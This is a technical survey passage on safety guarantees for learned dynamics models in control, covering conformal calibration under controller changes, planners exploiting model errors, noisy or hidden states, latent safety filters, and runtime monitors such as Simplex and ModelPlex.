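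Huang and colleagues used their five-variable linear plant to test whether CDDR's enlarged reachable sets keep their coverage after such changes. The calibration runs started at random points in a box and received a new random input at every step. The test runs changed the starting points, the inputs or both, without recalibration. One test started every run at a corner of the box. Another used a feedback controller that counteracted the sum of the five variables' deviations, up to the input limits. The harshest test combined a corner start with a constant input at one end of the allowed range, chosen to drive the state as far as possible from the middle.

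They compared CDDR with calibrating the states directly, either around the model's reachable sets or with boxes fitted to the recorded states. The table gives the percentage of test runs that stayed inside the sets, averaged over 20 calibrations. The target was 95%.

| Test runs | CDDR | Calibrated around the model's sets | Boxes without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
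| Corner starts | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts, constant extreme input | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

Random inputs partly cancel over five steps, so the calibration runs seldom came near the edge of what the plant can reach. A constant extreme input takes the state there every time. Controllers designed for performance often work at their input limits, as Huang and colleagues point out, so this test has some practical relevance. CDDR's sets already include every combination of allowed initial states and inputs, so only a change in the prediction error can reduce their coverage.

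### The noise part and the model part

For a linear plant, the prediction error at step k is the sum of two parts:

noise part = Σ Aᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁱ w(i)

model part = Σ Aᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁱ ΔM [x̂(i); u(i)]

Both sums run over the earlier steps i. A is the plant's true matrix, w(i) is the noise, and ΔM is the difference between the true and fitted matrices. The last bracket is the predicted state stacked on top of the input. The noise part has the same distribution under every controller, but the model part depends on the controller because ΔM multiplies the states and inputs the controller produces.

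For example, suppose the plant is x⁺ = 0.8x + u + w, where the noise w has magnitude at most 0.1, and the model is x⁺ = 0.786x + u. The noise contributes at most 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 to the prediction error. If the predicted state stays within 1 of zero, the model mismatch adds at most 0.014/(1 − 0.8) = 0.07, which is small by comparison. A controller that holds the state near 10 raises the mismatch contribution to about 0.7.

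Huang and colleagues show how to get a single bound that holds for every controller. If ρ bounds the normalised model part for all allowed starts and inputs, and the noise distribution stays the same, then replacing the calibrated threshold q with q + 2ρ preserves the guarantee. One ρ is needed because model error may have lowered the calibration scores below what noise alone would give, and the second because model error may raise the new run's score.

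But ρ is a worst-case bound on model error, and conformal prediction was supposed to make such a bound unnecessary. Huang and colleagues leave deriving ρ from data to future work. The coverage of at least 99.98% is therefore an empirical result for a linear plant that least squares had fitted well. They did not test a change of controller on a nonlinear plant, where the effect of noise also depends on which states the plant visits, so even the noise part of the error can change with the controller.

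### Choosing the best of many plans

The second problem can occur even if the new plans resemble the recorded ones. Suppose a planner compares 100 candidate plans, each with a true cost of 10 on the plant, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The lowest prediction is about 7.5 on average, so the chosen plan's true cost is about 2.5 higher than predicted, although the average error over all the plans is zero.

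Suppose the engineer has also calibrated the model on random plans and correctly found that it underestimates the cost by more than 1.64 in only 5% of cases. The chosen plan stays within this bound only if all 100 plans do, so a bound that holds for 95% of random plans holds for the chosen one with a probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Plans differ in true cost, so a low predicted cost is usually some evidence of a low true cost. If true costs vary as much as the model's errors do, on average half of a plan's predicted advantage is real. As a search narrows to the best plans, the remaining candidates have similar true costs, so the choice depends more on the model's errors.

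Requiring the limit to hold for all 100 plans at once corrects for the selection. By the union bound, each plan may then exceed the limit with a probability of 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration runs instead of 19. This works when the candidate plans are drawn at random, but not when a search uses the model's predictions to decide which plan to try next.

### Model exploitation

In reinforcement learning, software learns a controller, called a policy, that collects as much reward as possible. Model-based methods train the policy partly or wholly on a learned model, and researchers call the resulting problem model exploitation. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved that a policy's real return is at least its predicted return minus

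2γr(εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ)

Here r is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The model error εₘ and the policy change ε_π are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. εₘ is averaged over the states the old policy visited, and the ε_π terms account for the new policy visiting different states.

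The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01 and no policy change at all, it subtracts 198r, although the total return cannot exceed 100r. Janner and colleagues therefore also measured the model's error directly, by training a model on one policy's data and then optimising the policy without retraining the model. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. To address this, they started simulated runs from states that the real system had visited, kept these runs short, and used several models instead of one. They report that this prevented the policy from exploiting the model's errors in their experiments.

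The problem persists in recent systems. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that use world models, networks that predict how a scene changes in response to actions. One common planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round in a simulator. On a task that required an agent to pass through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

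Exploitation was common but not universal across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. In the wall task, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% after 20.

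The failures on the wall task also had an identifiable cause, an inconsistency in the training data. The agent moved twice as far per unit of action in the images as in the stored position data, and the model learned both rates. Its validation loss looked normal, but the search found plans that depended on the inconsistency. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

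*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some misranking is nearly unavoidable. For systems with finitely many states and actions, and any sufficiently rich set of policies, the model either ranks all the policies exactly in their true order or reverses at least one pair, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good. This also holds among near-optimal policies. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the misranking, and a tiny one is harmless.

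The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead one can plan before a misranking may exceed a chosen size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's error is at most 0.01 in total variation for every state and action, and the engineer tolerates misrankings of up to 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires an error of at most 0.0001. This result also needs a worst-case bound on the model error.

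Short horizons and frequent replanning seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests these two features as the likely reason. It cautions that its models of other tasks may be less accurate. In the wall task, stopping each search after 10 rounds and replanning raised the success rate to 88%. These results are good evidence about performance, but they don't bound the error of any particular plan.

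### Recalibrating after each update

An engineer could record new runs under the new controller and recalibrate the threshold. But if the controller uses the threshold as a safety margin, a new threshold changes the controller, which changes the errors the threshold is supposed to cover. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes the same circular dependence for a controller surrounded by other agents, which react differently when it keeps a wider margin.

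*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibrating once makes a safe system unsafe. The model is ẋ = u, the plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and x must stay at or above zero. Each run starts with x between 0 and 1 and lasts 2 units of time. During calibration the input is always −0.3, which moves the plant upward, so every run is safe. The 90% threshold for the vector-field error along a run is about 1.34.

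The new controller uses this threshold as its margin, choosing an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x so that the model moves away from the boundary fast enough to offset an error of 1.34. The plant responds in the opposite direction, and every run crosses zero. The error equals (2 + x)u, so the larger input increases it, and it exceeds 1.34 from the start. Few engineers would accept a model that predicts the wrong direction of motion, but the example proves that the original coverage need not carry over at all.

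Their solution limits how far the margin can move at each update. Suppose the error score of any run changes by at most κ times the change in the margin. If r is the current margin and q is the threshold measured under the current controller, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

For a current margin r = 2, a measured threshold q = 1.7 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid next margin r′ is 1.77. With this margin, the guarantee covers the next controller before anyone runs it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins settle near a fixed value if κ is below 1/3 and the thresholds are measured accurately enough.

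The test used a simulated robot in a maze with 17 obstacles, with 200 calibration runs per update and a target coverage of 90%. Calibrating only once covered the error in 66.8% of runs, and setting the margin to the latest threshold covered it in 87.2%. With the allowance for change, coverage was 99.8%. The robot hit no obstacles under any of the three methods, including the two that missed the coverage target.

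Computing κ requires Lipschitz constants for the plant, the model and the controller, and the value the formula gives grows exponentially with the length of a run. Engineers can instead estimate κ from data, with some loss of confidence, but this has the same difficulties as any Lipschitz estimate. Each update also requires another batch of real runs.

### Reweighting the old runs

Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old calibration runs, weighting each by the ratio of its likelihood under the new conditions to its likelihood under the old ones. For a change of controller, this ratio can be computed without knowing the plant's dynamics, because the plant's response has the same probability in both cases and cancels. Only the probabilities of the starting state and of each input remain.

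The weights quickly become useless as runs get longer. Suppose the calibration inputs were spread evenly over their range and the new controller draws only from the upper half. A calibration run then has a positive weight only if all its inputs lie in the upper half. For five steps, this is true of one run in 32, or about three of 100 runs, and for 50 steps, of about one in 10¹⁵. A constant extreme input, as in Huang and colleagues' harshest test, has probability zero under random inputs, so no weighting can represent it.

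If the engineer has to estimate the probabilities, this adds another error, which can lower the coverage. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of evaluating such weights, especially in high dimensions, has held back the practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift.

### Assuming a limit on the shift

Robust conformal prediction does not need the new distribution itself, only a limit τ on its total variation distance from the old one. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi and colleagues apply the limit to the distribution of scores. No event's probability can change by more than τ, so they aim for coverage of 1 − α + τ on the old distribution to be sure of 1 − α on the new one. With L calibration runs, the threshold is the score with rank

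(L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(1 − α + τ), rounded up

For the car powertrain, they assumed τ = 4% and wanted 95% coverage. With 10,000 runs, this means using the 9,902nd smallest score instead of the 9,501st. For the quadcopter, they wanted 99.99% coverage and assumed no shift. They could have allowed for almost none anyway, because the method requires τ to be smaller than α, which was only 0.01%.

The calibration data contain no information about τ, and a change of controller can make it very large. In Huang and colleagues' harshest test, the model-free boxes' coverage fell from 97.7% to 11.3%, so τ was at least 86% for that score. In the 100-plan example, τ is at least 94%. An allowance of a few per cent is plausible for a slightly inaccurate simulator, but not for a controller optimised on the model.

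*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the input states into regions and calibrates each separately. Within a region, it bounds the effect of the shift using the region's diameter and a Lipschitz constant for the prediction error. Smaller regions tighten this bound, but the engineer still has to know the Lipschitz constant.

### Keeping the controller where the bound holds

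A worst-case error bound that holds throughout a valid domain covers every plan whose tube stays inside it. This includes the plan that a search selects, because the error does not exceed the bound at any state in the domain. This is why the planner built by Knuth and colleagues could optimise freely within its domain, while the version that ignored model error went far off course.

Restricting only the inputs is not enough. Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in the training data. In the wall task, the search later lost 37% of solved problems, down from 52% without the limit. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

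Checking the model's predicted states does not help much either. For 95% of the failing plans in the cube task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. The planner had selected these plans because their predicted outcomes looked good. A sound check has to cover every state the plant could reach, which requires a tube that includes the error bound.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) proposes handling a probabilistic model's uncertainty in a targeted way to reduce exploitation. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is high wherever the model is wrong. In the wall task, Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five models disagreed, and the success rate rose from 39% to 61%, well short of the 82% achieved with corrected data. Models trained on the same faulty positions can make the same mistake, which a penalty on disagreement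 would miss.

Their own method reached 76%. It trains a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. This makes exploitation less frequent but does not bound the remaining error.

A valid domain also restricts the controller. In the scalar example, 0.6 lies outside [−0.5, 0.5], so the engineer must take measurements near 0.6 before trying to hold the state there. The measurements would show that an input of 0.384 balances the plant at that point, but that the balance is unstable, so no constant input can keep the state there.

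## What changes when the state is measured with noise or not measured at all?

Most of the methods above need recordings of every state variable, and many need those recordings to be exact. Sensors add noise, and many machines have variables that no sensor measures. Engineers can allow for noise if they know how large it is. Hidden variables are harder, because two machines can produce identical recordings even if only one is safe.

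### How noise affects the fit

Suppose a sensor reads the state every Δt with an error of at most ε. The simplest estimate of the rate of change is the difference between two successive readings divided by Δt. If one reading is too high by ε and the other too low by ε, the estimate is wrong by 2ε/Δt. For ε = 0.002 and Δt = 0.05, this is 0.08. In the scalar example, the fitted line's vector-field error is at most 0.05 on the data interval, but estimates this rough cannot confirm that bound.

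Halving Δt doubles the noise error. Increasing Δt increases a second error, because the difference quotient gives the average rate over the interval instead of the rate at its start. The two rates differ by at most MΔt/2, where M is the largest magnitude of the state's second derivative. The bound on the total error is smallest when Δt = 2√(ε/M), and it then equals 2√(εM). In the scalar example M is about 0.2, so the best interval is 0.2, and the error can still reach 0.04.

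Measurement noise can still hide errors in the vector field when a neural ODE is trained on states instead of derivatives. Over 0.05 units of time, a vector-field error of 0.08 moves the state by only 0.004, and the measurement errors in two readings can differ by that much.

Averaging many readings reduces random errors, but noise can also bias the fit. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one is likely to be lower, so the plant seems to have moved down, and the reverse happens after a reading that is too low. The fitted model therefore pulls the state towards the middle of the data more strongly than the plant does.

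In a linear plant with one variable, each step multiplies the state by a factor a. With unlimited data, least squares on noisy readings estimates a as a·S/(S + V), where S is the variance of the true states and V is the variance of the noise. For example, the unstable plant ẋ = 0.01x has a true factor of 1.0005 when readings are 0.05 units of time apart. If the states are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.018, the fitted factor is 0.9995. This corresponds to ẋ = −0.01x, the stable model from the earlier example of a reversed sign, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct the error. Engineers can reduce the bias by treating the true starting state of each run as unknown and estimating it from many readings.

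### Calibrating with noisy outputs

CDDR, which enlarges a model's reachable sets by a calibrated prediction error, remains valid when the fitted model is biased. But when sensors are noisy, the calibration compares predictions with sensor readings, while the guarantee has to cover the true state.

Huang and colleagues therefore assume the engineer knows a bound ε that measurement noise exceeds with probability at most α_v. They enlarge the sets by ε twice. The prediction starts from the first reading, which may lie up to ε outside the set of starting states, so they enlarge that set before passing it through the model. At each later step, the calibrated set covers the reading, but the true state may be up to ε from that reading, so they enlarge the set again. The model can shrink or amplify the first enlargement, but the second is always ε.

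With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, a new run of N steps stays in the resulting sets with probability at least

1 − α − (N + 1)α_v

Here α is the permitted probability that the run's largest normalised error, measured against the readings, exceeds the threshold. The run has N + 1 measurements, including the one at the start, and the union bound adds the probabilities that each measurement's noise exceeds ε. Noise values within a run may depend on each other, but the noise in different runs must be independent and have the same distribution.

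Huang and colleagues tested this on their five-variable linear plant, using three noise distributions with the same variance and a target of 95%. For five-step runs, ε was 0.002 for uniform noise, 0.0041 for normal noise and 0.0078 for a distribution with heavier tails. The sets contained every test state in all 20 calibrations. Longer runs need a larger ε, but with normal noise it would rise only from 0.0041 to about 0.0047 for 50 steps.

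The theorem for noisy measurements is presented for linear models, and the nonlinear extension is presented for noise-free measurements. But like the noise-free theorem, the noisy-measurement theorem also holds for a neural ODE with a sound enclosure. If the model's trajectories separate quickly, the error in the first measurement grows and the sets become large.

Some knowledge of the noise is necessary, because without it a reading is compatible with any state. Suppose a thermometer always reads 5 degrees too low. The recordings and calibration scores are the same as for a cooler machine with a perfect thermometer, so no analysis of them can reveal the fault. If the limit is 80 degrees, the machine exceeds it whenever the thermometer reads more than 75. The engineer has to get ε from the sensor's specification or by comparing the sensor with a better one. For its guarantee to hold under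 measurement noise, matrix-zonotope reachability also needs a bound that depends on the plant's unknown matrix.

### Two plants with the same recordings

Suppose a motor has a speed sensor but no thermometer. Its speed ω follows ω̇ = −ω + u, where u is the input, and T is the temperature of its windings above that of the room. Two motors differ only in how well they cool:

motor 1: Ṫ = −T + ω²

motor 2: Ṫ = −0.25T + ω²

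Both motors start at T = 0 and run at a constant speed of 1, and the windings fail at T = 2. Motor 1's temperature approaches 1, which is safe. Motor 2's temperature approaches 4 and passes 2 after about 2.8 units of time.

The two motors produce the same speed recordings for every possible input, so they yield the same neural ODE and calibrated threshold. Proofs and coverage guarantees about speed can be correct for both motors, but they don't determine the temperature. Unlike plants that differ only outside the recorded range, these motors can't be told apart by collecting more speed data.

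A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some period determine its state. For a linear system ẋ = Ax with n variables and output y = Cx, the output and its derivatives are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. The system is observable exactly when the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. A cart with a position sensor is observable, because its speed is the rate of change of its position. The motors are not observable, because temperature has no effect on speed.

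A system can be observable in theory but not in practice. Suppose heat weakens the motor slightly, so that ω̇ = −ω + u − 0.01T. The engineer can now calculate T = 100(u − ω − ω̇), but an error of 0.08 in the estimated derivative becomes an error of 8 in the temperature, four times the limit.

This calculation also requires the motor's equation. If the engineer has to learn the equation from speeds and inputs, a model in which the motor gets twice as hot but its speed is half as sensitive to heat fits the recordings equally well. To check a temperature limit, the engineer has to measure the temperature at least some of the time, or know the physics that fixes the temperature scale.

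### What past readings can recover

When sensors don't measure some of the state variables, engineers often train a model on several recent readings, y(t), y(t − τ), y(t − 2τ) and so on, called delay coordinates. For example, two recent positions of a pendulum give roughly the same information as its position and speed.

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that a series of past output readings can stand in for the unmeasured state in nearly all smooth systems without noise or inputs. If the states form a bounded space of dimension d, 2d + 1 readings are enough to tell all the states apart. A model that uses these readings as its coordinates, called delay coordinates, can predict future outputs and reproduce properties that do not depend on the choice of coordinates, such as the number of attractors and whether an equilibrium is stable.

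The theorem has exceptions, including motors whose temperature does not affect their speed. It also does not limit how much delay coordinates can amplify noise. A speed computed from two positions taken τ apart, each with an error of up to ε, can be wrong by as much as 2ε/τ. Even when delay coordinates determine a hidden temperature, they do not give it in degrees.

### Errors in a learned latent state

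A network can also learn its own summary of the measurements, called a latent state. In the latent neural ODE of *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018), each time series has its own initial latent state, and all follow the same latent differential equation. An encoder network infers the initial state by reading the measurements backwards in time, according to *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods for Learning* (2020), and a decoder turns the latent trajectory into predicted measurements. *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (2019) improves the encoder and provides explicit uncertainty estimates for the latent states. The trained model produces these estimates itself, so they do not bound its error.

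Robots increasingly use world models with the same basic parts, which take camera images as measurements. A proof about the latent dynamics applies to the physical robot only if someone bounds several errors:

- The encoder may assign the same latent state to a safe and an unsafe physical state.
- The latent dynamics may predict a different latent state from the one the encoder later computes from the next image.
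- The decoder may turn a correct latent state into wrong measurements, which matters if the safety property refers to those measurements.
- The safety property has to be translated into latent space, usually by training a classifier to recognise unsafe latent states, and the classifier may be wrong.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) summarises two margins that a proof in latent space needs. One is proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. The other covers the encoder and equals the largest drop in safety between physical states encoded as the same latent state.

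The second margin can be infinite. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) concludes that a missing feature requires only a finite margin if it contracts, but that no latent proof is possible if the feature is hidden, unstable and unbounded. The temperature of motor 2 is a feature that contracts. If the motor's speed never exceeds 1 and its temperature starts below 4, the temperature stays below 4. Someone who knows the cooling equation can therefore prove a limit of 4 without measuring the temperature, but cannot prove a limit of 2.

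In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to calibrate the error of the latent dynamics, the region of latent space that the data cover, and the classifier's threshold. They divide the permitted miss rate for the dynamics error equally among a plan's steps to cover the whole plan. They record runs with random starts and goals to make exchangeability plausible, but a planner that optimises over the model can still break this assumption. The same problem affects the classifier's threshold, which limits only how often the classifier accepts a random unsafe image.

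### Latent safety filters

A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes a safer one if necessary. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one that works entirely in the latent space of a world model. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative when the latent state z shows a failure, such as spilled sweets. The filter then uses a function V that satisfies

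V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent state the model predicts after action a. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, and the filter takes over when V falls below a small positive threshold.

The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, with 250 starting states from which an exact calculation showed that the car could stay safe. Using camera images and the car's heading, the filter kept the car safe for 240 of these starting states. A filter trained in the same way on the true state and dynamics kept it safe for 246.

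The next test used a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of sweets. Without the filter, a deliberately poor controller spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it did so in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were of one sweet each. This is a clear improvement, but with so few runs, the true failure rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%, at 95% confidence. The filter also worked on bags of the same brand in other colours, but failed to prevent spills from some bags of another brand, which were stiffer.

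Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed V would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V may all contain errors.

Missing training data can make a safety filter that relies on a learned world model too cautious or too confident. When a simulated car's world model was trained on data with no right turns, the filter treated states that required one as unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which the model had no data on cars entering a certain forbidden region and predicted that a car there would jump to a safe place.

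The new filter also counts a prediction as a failure if the networks in an ensemble disagree about it by more than a threshold. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 random starts, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. The share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%.

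The conformal guarantee in this method ensures that the filter rarely raises a false alarm on predictions like those in the training data, but it does not limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger. Seo and colleagues call the guarantee a component-level assurance and leave assurance for the whole system to future work.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement among the ensemble's models stayed low there. Their filter instead measures how far each predicted latent state is from the one the encoder computes from the next image. Their theorem bounds the share of time steps at which this error exceeds an adjustable radius, but not the share of runs that fail. Because they measure the error in latent space, it can stay small when the encoder leaves out the hazard.

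### Hazards missing from the latent state

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied a problem like the motor's hidden temperature on a real robot. The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. Over 20 trials, a filter with only an ordinary camera failed 85% of the time, while a filter that also had an infrared camera never failed.

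Kim and colleagues estimated that the ordinary camera removed 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while the infrared one removed 80%. A classifier trained on the ordinary camera's images was still 87% accurate, but only 63% accurate when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, so a simple accuracy test would have missed how little information those images contained about safety.

Sometimes a camera can record a failure but not provide the information needed to predict it. In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, the model made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues found that training with the extra sensor can help even if the robot later has only a camera, although the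 robot becomes more cautious.

An encoder may also discard information that is visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block. The images showed the block, but the world model was trained only to predict its own next latent state and infer the actions taken, and it did not retain the block's position. They compared the original encoder with one trained jointly on those objectives and safety labels, and with a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They calibrated the filter for each encoder to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions.

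| Encoder | Dangerous actions accepted | Dangers due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Trained jointly on safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, including the one that could not detect the block. That filter met the target by refusing many safe actions and handling the more common wall collisions well, but it accepted about one in seven of the actions that the block made dangerous. The conformal guarantee permits this because it averages over all dangerous actions. The guarantee applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's actions to future work.

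The separate encoder solved most of the problem because the images contained the missing information. It could not have done the same for the wax, whose temperature the ordinary camera barely recorded.

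## Can a running system detect that its model has failed and recover?

A running system can test its model by comparing each new measurement with the model's prediction. If they disagree, a simpler fallback controller can take over. This comparison is a form of model invalidation, repeated at every time step instead of once on a finished recording. Engineers have tried it on a real quadrotor.

### From prediction to alarm

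At each time step, the monitor runs the model from the latest reading to compute a set that must contain the next reading if the model's error bound and the noise limit are correct. If the next reading falls outside the set, the monitor switches to the fallback controller.

Suppose the engineer in the scalar example reads the state every 0.1 units of time, with an error of at most 0.002. From a reading y, the fitted model predicts that the next state will be 0.919y. A vector-field error of up to 0.05 can move the plant 0.0048 away from that prediction, and the errors in the two readings can add another 0.0038. So if the errors stay within these bounds, the next reading must lie within about 0.009 of 0.919y. If the plant is at 1.05, the model predicts 0.964, but the plant moves to 1.062, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first check.

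A reachability tool can compute the set of states that a neural ODE can reach. An alarm raised when a measurement falls outside this set proves that some assumption is false, but either a faulty sensor or a faulty model could be the cause.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for switching controllers is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

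*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. The computer runs the fast program, prevents it from adding or changing items, and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead.

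Control commands are harder to check for correctness, so Simplex checks whether a command would leave the plant in a state that the simple controller can handle. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

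*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as a set of safe states in which the fallback controller can keep the plant forever. Because the monitor acts only at intervals, engineers often shrink this set by the distance the plant could travel in one interval, and switch to the fallback controller when the state leaves the smaller set.

In the traditional design, the fallback controller then stays in charge permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrain the neural network controller while the fallback runs and let it resume control later. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof about the fallback controller with runtime checks, so the fallback can be a neural network too.

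### Deriving the checks from a proof

Simplex does not check whether the plant still behaves like the verified model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the verified model and proves what passing them implies.

Their main example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. A controller sets the net inflow f, between −1 and 1 litre per second, at least once every ε seconds. In the verified model, f never exceeds (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. Simply monitoring whether x exceeds m would raise the alarm only after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex instead asks whether any run of the model leads from the last measured state to the new one. A theorem prover simplifies this question in advance, and the conditions it cannot settle for all cases become the run-time check:

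−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + ft, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0

Here x⁺ is the new level and t is the time since the last decision. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and its controller acts every 2 seconds. With an inflow of 0.4 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.8 litres at the next check. If it contains 9.9, the check fails while there is still room in the tank. Real measurements would almost never satisfy the equation exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer also derive checks that allow for limited sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbance.

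They prove that the current state is safe if the model is safe, the starting state is allowed and every pair of successive measurements has passed the model monitor. The second of the three monitors, a controller monitor, checks each command before it reaches the machine and replaces any that the verified controller could not have issued. The third, a prediction monitor, examines every state the plant could reach before the next check, assuming the plant deviates from the model by at most a fixed amount. It calls the fallback controller if any of those states could be unsafe.

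That fixed amount is another bound on model error, like δ in a differential inclusion. Without it, Mitsch and Platzer promise only "best-effort mitigation", because a plant that may deviate by any amount can become unsafe between two measurements. With ModelPlex, the engineer therefore has to assume less, but must still assume something about the unknown plant.

The checks can provably be derived automatically for a class of models whose differential equations have explicit solutions. Neural ODEs usually lack explicit solutions, so an engineer could instead compute the predicted sets with a reachability tool, but would then have to prove separately that passing the checks implies safety.

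### States the plant has not visited

In the scalar example, every check passes as long as the state stays between −0.5 and 0.5, however long the machine runs. The checks compare the model with the plant only in states the plant has already visited, but a safety proof must also cover the states it may reach next.

A finite set of checks supports conclusions about new states only when combined with a separate limit on how quickly the model's error can change. Past checks also do not protect against a motor that breaks a moment later.

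### False alarms and delay

Sensor noise forces the engineer to choose between false alarms and slow detection. The tolerance of 0.009 rules out false alarms as long as the assumed limits hold. But noise can also hide a real failure, so this monitor is certain to detect a constant vector-field error only if the error exceeds about 0.13, although the model's error is supposed to stay below 0.05. Comparing readings 0.5 time units apart lowers the detection threshold to about 0.07, but gives the plant five times as long to move before an alarm.

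If the noise is unbounded, false alarms are unavoidable. Suppose prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the monitor checks ten times per second, and a model failure raises the average error by two standard deviations. The table compares a CUSUM test, which accumulates evidence over several checks, with two monitors that test each error separately.

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect the failure |
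|---|---|---|
| One error above 3 standard deviations | 74 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| One error above 5 standard deviations | 4 days | 74 seconds |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 8 | 32 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

The CUSUM test keeps a running score S. At each check it replaces S with max(0, S + z − k), where z is the error in standard deviations, and raises an alarm when S exceeds h. Random errors mostly cancel, while a persistent shift accumulates. But a shift smaller than k adds less than the test subtracts at each check, so the monitor may take a very long time to detect it.

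*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) does not assume a particular noise distribution. Its tests work like a gambler who bets that the data have changed and raises the alarm after winning enough. A gambler who starts long before the change has usually lost money by then and has to win it back, which delays the alarm. The method therefore starts a new bet at every time step.

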